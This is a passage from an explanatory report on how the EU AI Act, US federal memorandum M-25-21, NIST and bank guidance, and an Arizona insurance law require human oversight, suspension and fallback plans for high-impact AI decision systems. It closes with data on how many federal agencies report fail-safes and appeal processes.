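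The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. According to National Law Review, these uses include employment, education and credit assessment, and the duties were previously due to apply from 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

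The Act will cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely.

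The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

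Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to stop using a system, but it doesn't require them to have a fallback ready or to reopen past decisions. Article 15 of the 2024 text mentions backup plans, but only as one way to make a system robust.

A separate duty comes closer to requiring a written plan. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities, and companies that use high-risk AI to assess people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the system. In the 2024 text, this assessment must include what the organisation will do if the risks it identifies occur. An organisation could meet that requirement with a complaints procedure and no fallback.

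Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months is enough to cover the insurer's 38 days, but if an error goes unnoticed for eight months, the records from the first two months may be gone. An organisation should keep its logs for as long as an error could plausibly stay hidden, plus the time people have to appeal, as far as privacy law allows.

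The home insurer in the example would probably not have these duties, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not the handling of home insurance claims.

### United States federal agencies

American federal agencies must already plan for how they would stop using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. This requirement comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum exempts national security systems and limited pilots that meet certain conditions.

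Agencies must have a plan to stop using a high-impact AI system if it doesn't perform at an appropriate level, and to keep it out of use until they have corrected the problem. They also have to test the system before use, monitor it, train its operators and assess its effects. The assessment compares the system's expected benefit with the agency's existing processes, so officials at least have to consider how the work would get done without AI.

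The duty to have a fail-safe is weaker, because agencies need one that minimises the risk of significant harm only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". A switch that turns the system off might satisfy this even if nobody is ready to do the system's work. People harmed by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". None of the minimum practices requires an agency to look for wrong decisions that nobody has appealed.

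An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries of them where the law allows. The memorandum itself gives the public no rights, so a person who receives a wrong decision can't use it to demand a fallback.

### Guidance and sector rules

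The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that organisations assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating AI systems that don't work as intended. It also recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk data or AI from other companies. These recommendations are closer to a fallback plan than anything in Article 26, but they are voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires them.

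American bank regulators also rely on guidance. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on models, and Guynn (2026) sent the new text to the Federal Reserve's supervisors in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and agents. Under it, a bank's monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems. If a model gets worse, the regulators suggest adjusting or redeveloping it, but they do not mention a substitute to use in the meantime.

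Supervisors won't criticize banks merely for departing from this guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

Arizona requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or direct denial of prior authorisation that involves medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. These requirements come from the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) and have been in effect since 1 July 2026.

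The enacted text of this law never mentions AI, although the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as protecting patients from AI. An earlier draft from the Arizona Legislature would have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The final version covers advice from any source, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI. But it doesn't require a fallback or cover wrong approvals.

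### Reviewers in name only

Critics of human oversight can object that an organisation may satisfy such rules by naming a reviewer who approves everything. If an insurer sends its medical director 400 proposed denials in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. If 9% of the proposals are wrong and she approves 500 in a row, she has probably signed about 45 wrong denials.

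Regulators have tried to prevent this by specifying what a reviewer needs. The EU requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support. American bank regulators describe "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to bring about changes, but they are referring to experts who examine the model as a whole, not staff who approve single outputs.

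Arizona requires independent judgement for every denial. The standard is clear, but the law doesn't set a minimum review time or require evidence that the director formed her own view. The Arizona House of Representatives notes that existing law already required directors to sign written denials and explain them. Patients can also appeal, ultimately to an independent reviewer outside the insurer. That review protects better against a director who approves every proposed denial, but it helps only patients who appeal.

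All of these conditions make a real check more likely, but meeting them doesn't show that one takes place. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong advice misled even trained physicians, who were free to reject it. M-25-21 comes closest to requiring a test of reviewers because agencies must periodically assess their operators, but it doesn't specify whether the assessment should measure hit and false-alarm rates.

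A nominal reviewer can also help an agency avoid the rules altogether. If an official formally makes the decision, the agency can argue that the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that the agencies judged not to be. According to Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, many of them gave the principal-basis test as the reason.

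Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, which partly addresses this problem. But officials still have to judge how much the output influenced that human. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover more systems, including many that matter little, so agencies would have more paperwork.

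### How many organisations have plans

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts what agencies reported about their 445 high-impact systems for 2025, which gives some idea of how many agencies have followed these rules.

| | Human fail-safe | Appeal process |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 37 | 16 |
| In progress | 81 | 78 |
| Not applicable | 10 | 34 |
| Not stated | 317 | 317 |

Agencies reported an established fail-safe for 8% of the 445 systems, but this figure probably understates how many exist. An agency that left the field blank may still have one, and some of the systems were not yet in use. Among the 128 systems with an answer, 29% had an established fail-safe. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that even among high-impact systems already in use, over 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

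Some agencies added information around 3 April 2026, the deadline to meet the requirements or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the high-impact systems, filled in the missing fields for the 90 it was using. AI Analytics' count does not appear to include this update. Even if all 90 have a fail-safe and none was counted before, the total would be 127 of 445, or 29%.

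The deadline led some agencies to stop some uses of AI. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards, and Veterans Affairs retired four systems or returned them to development. The Department of Energy instead reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update by the time of FedScoop's report.

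These descriptions come from the agencies themselves and cover only the US federal government, so they don't show how common fallback plans are in companies, hospitals or other governments. An agency that reports an "established" fail-safe may not have tested it, and FedScoop does not report what staff used in place of the systems they paused. The budget office could learn more by asking each agency when it last worked without the system, how many cases staff completed and how many they got wrong.
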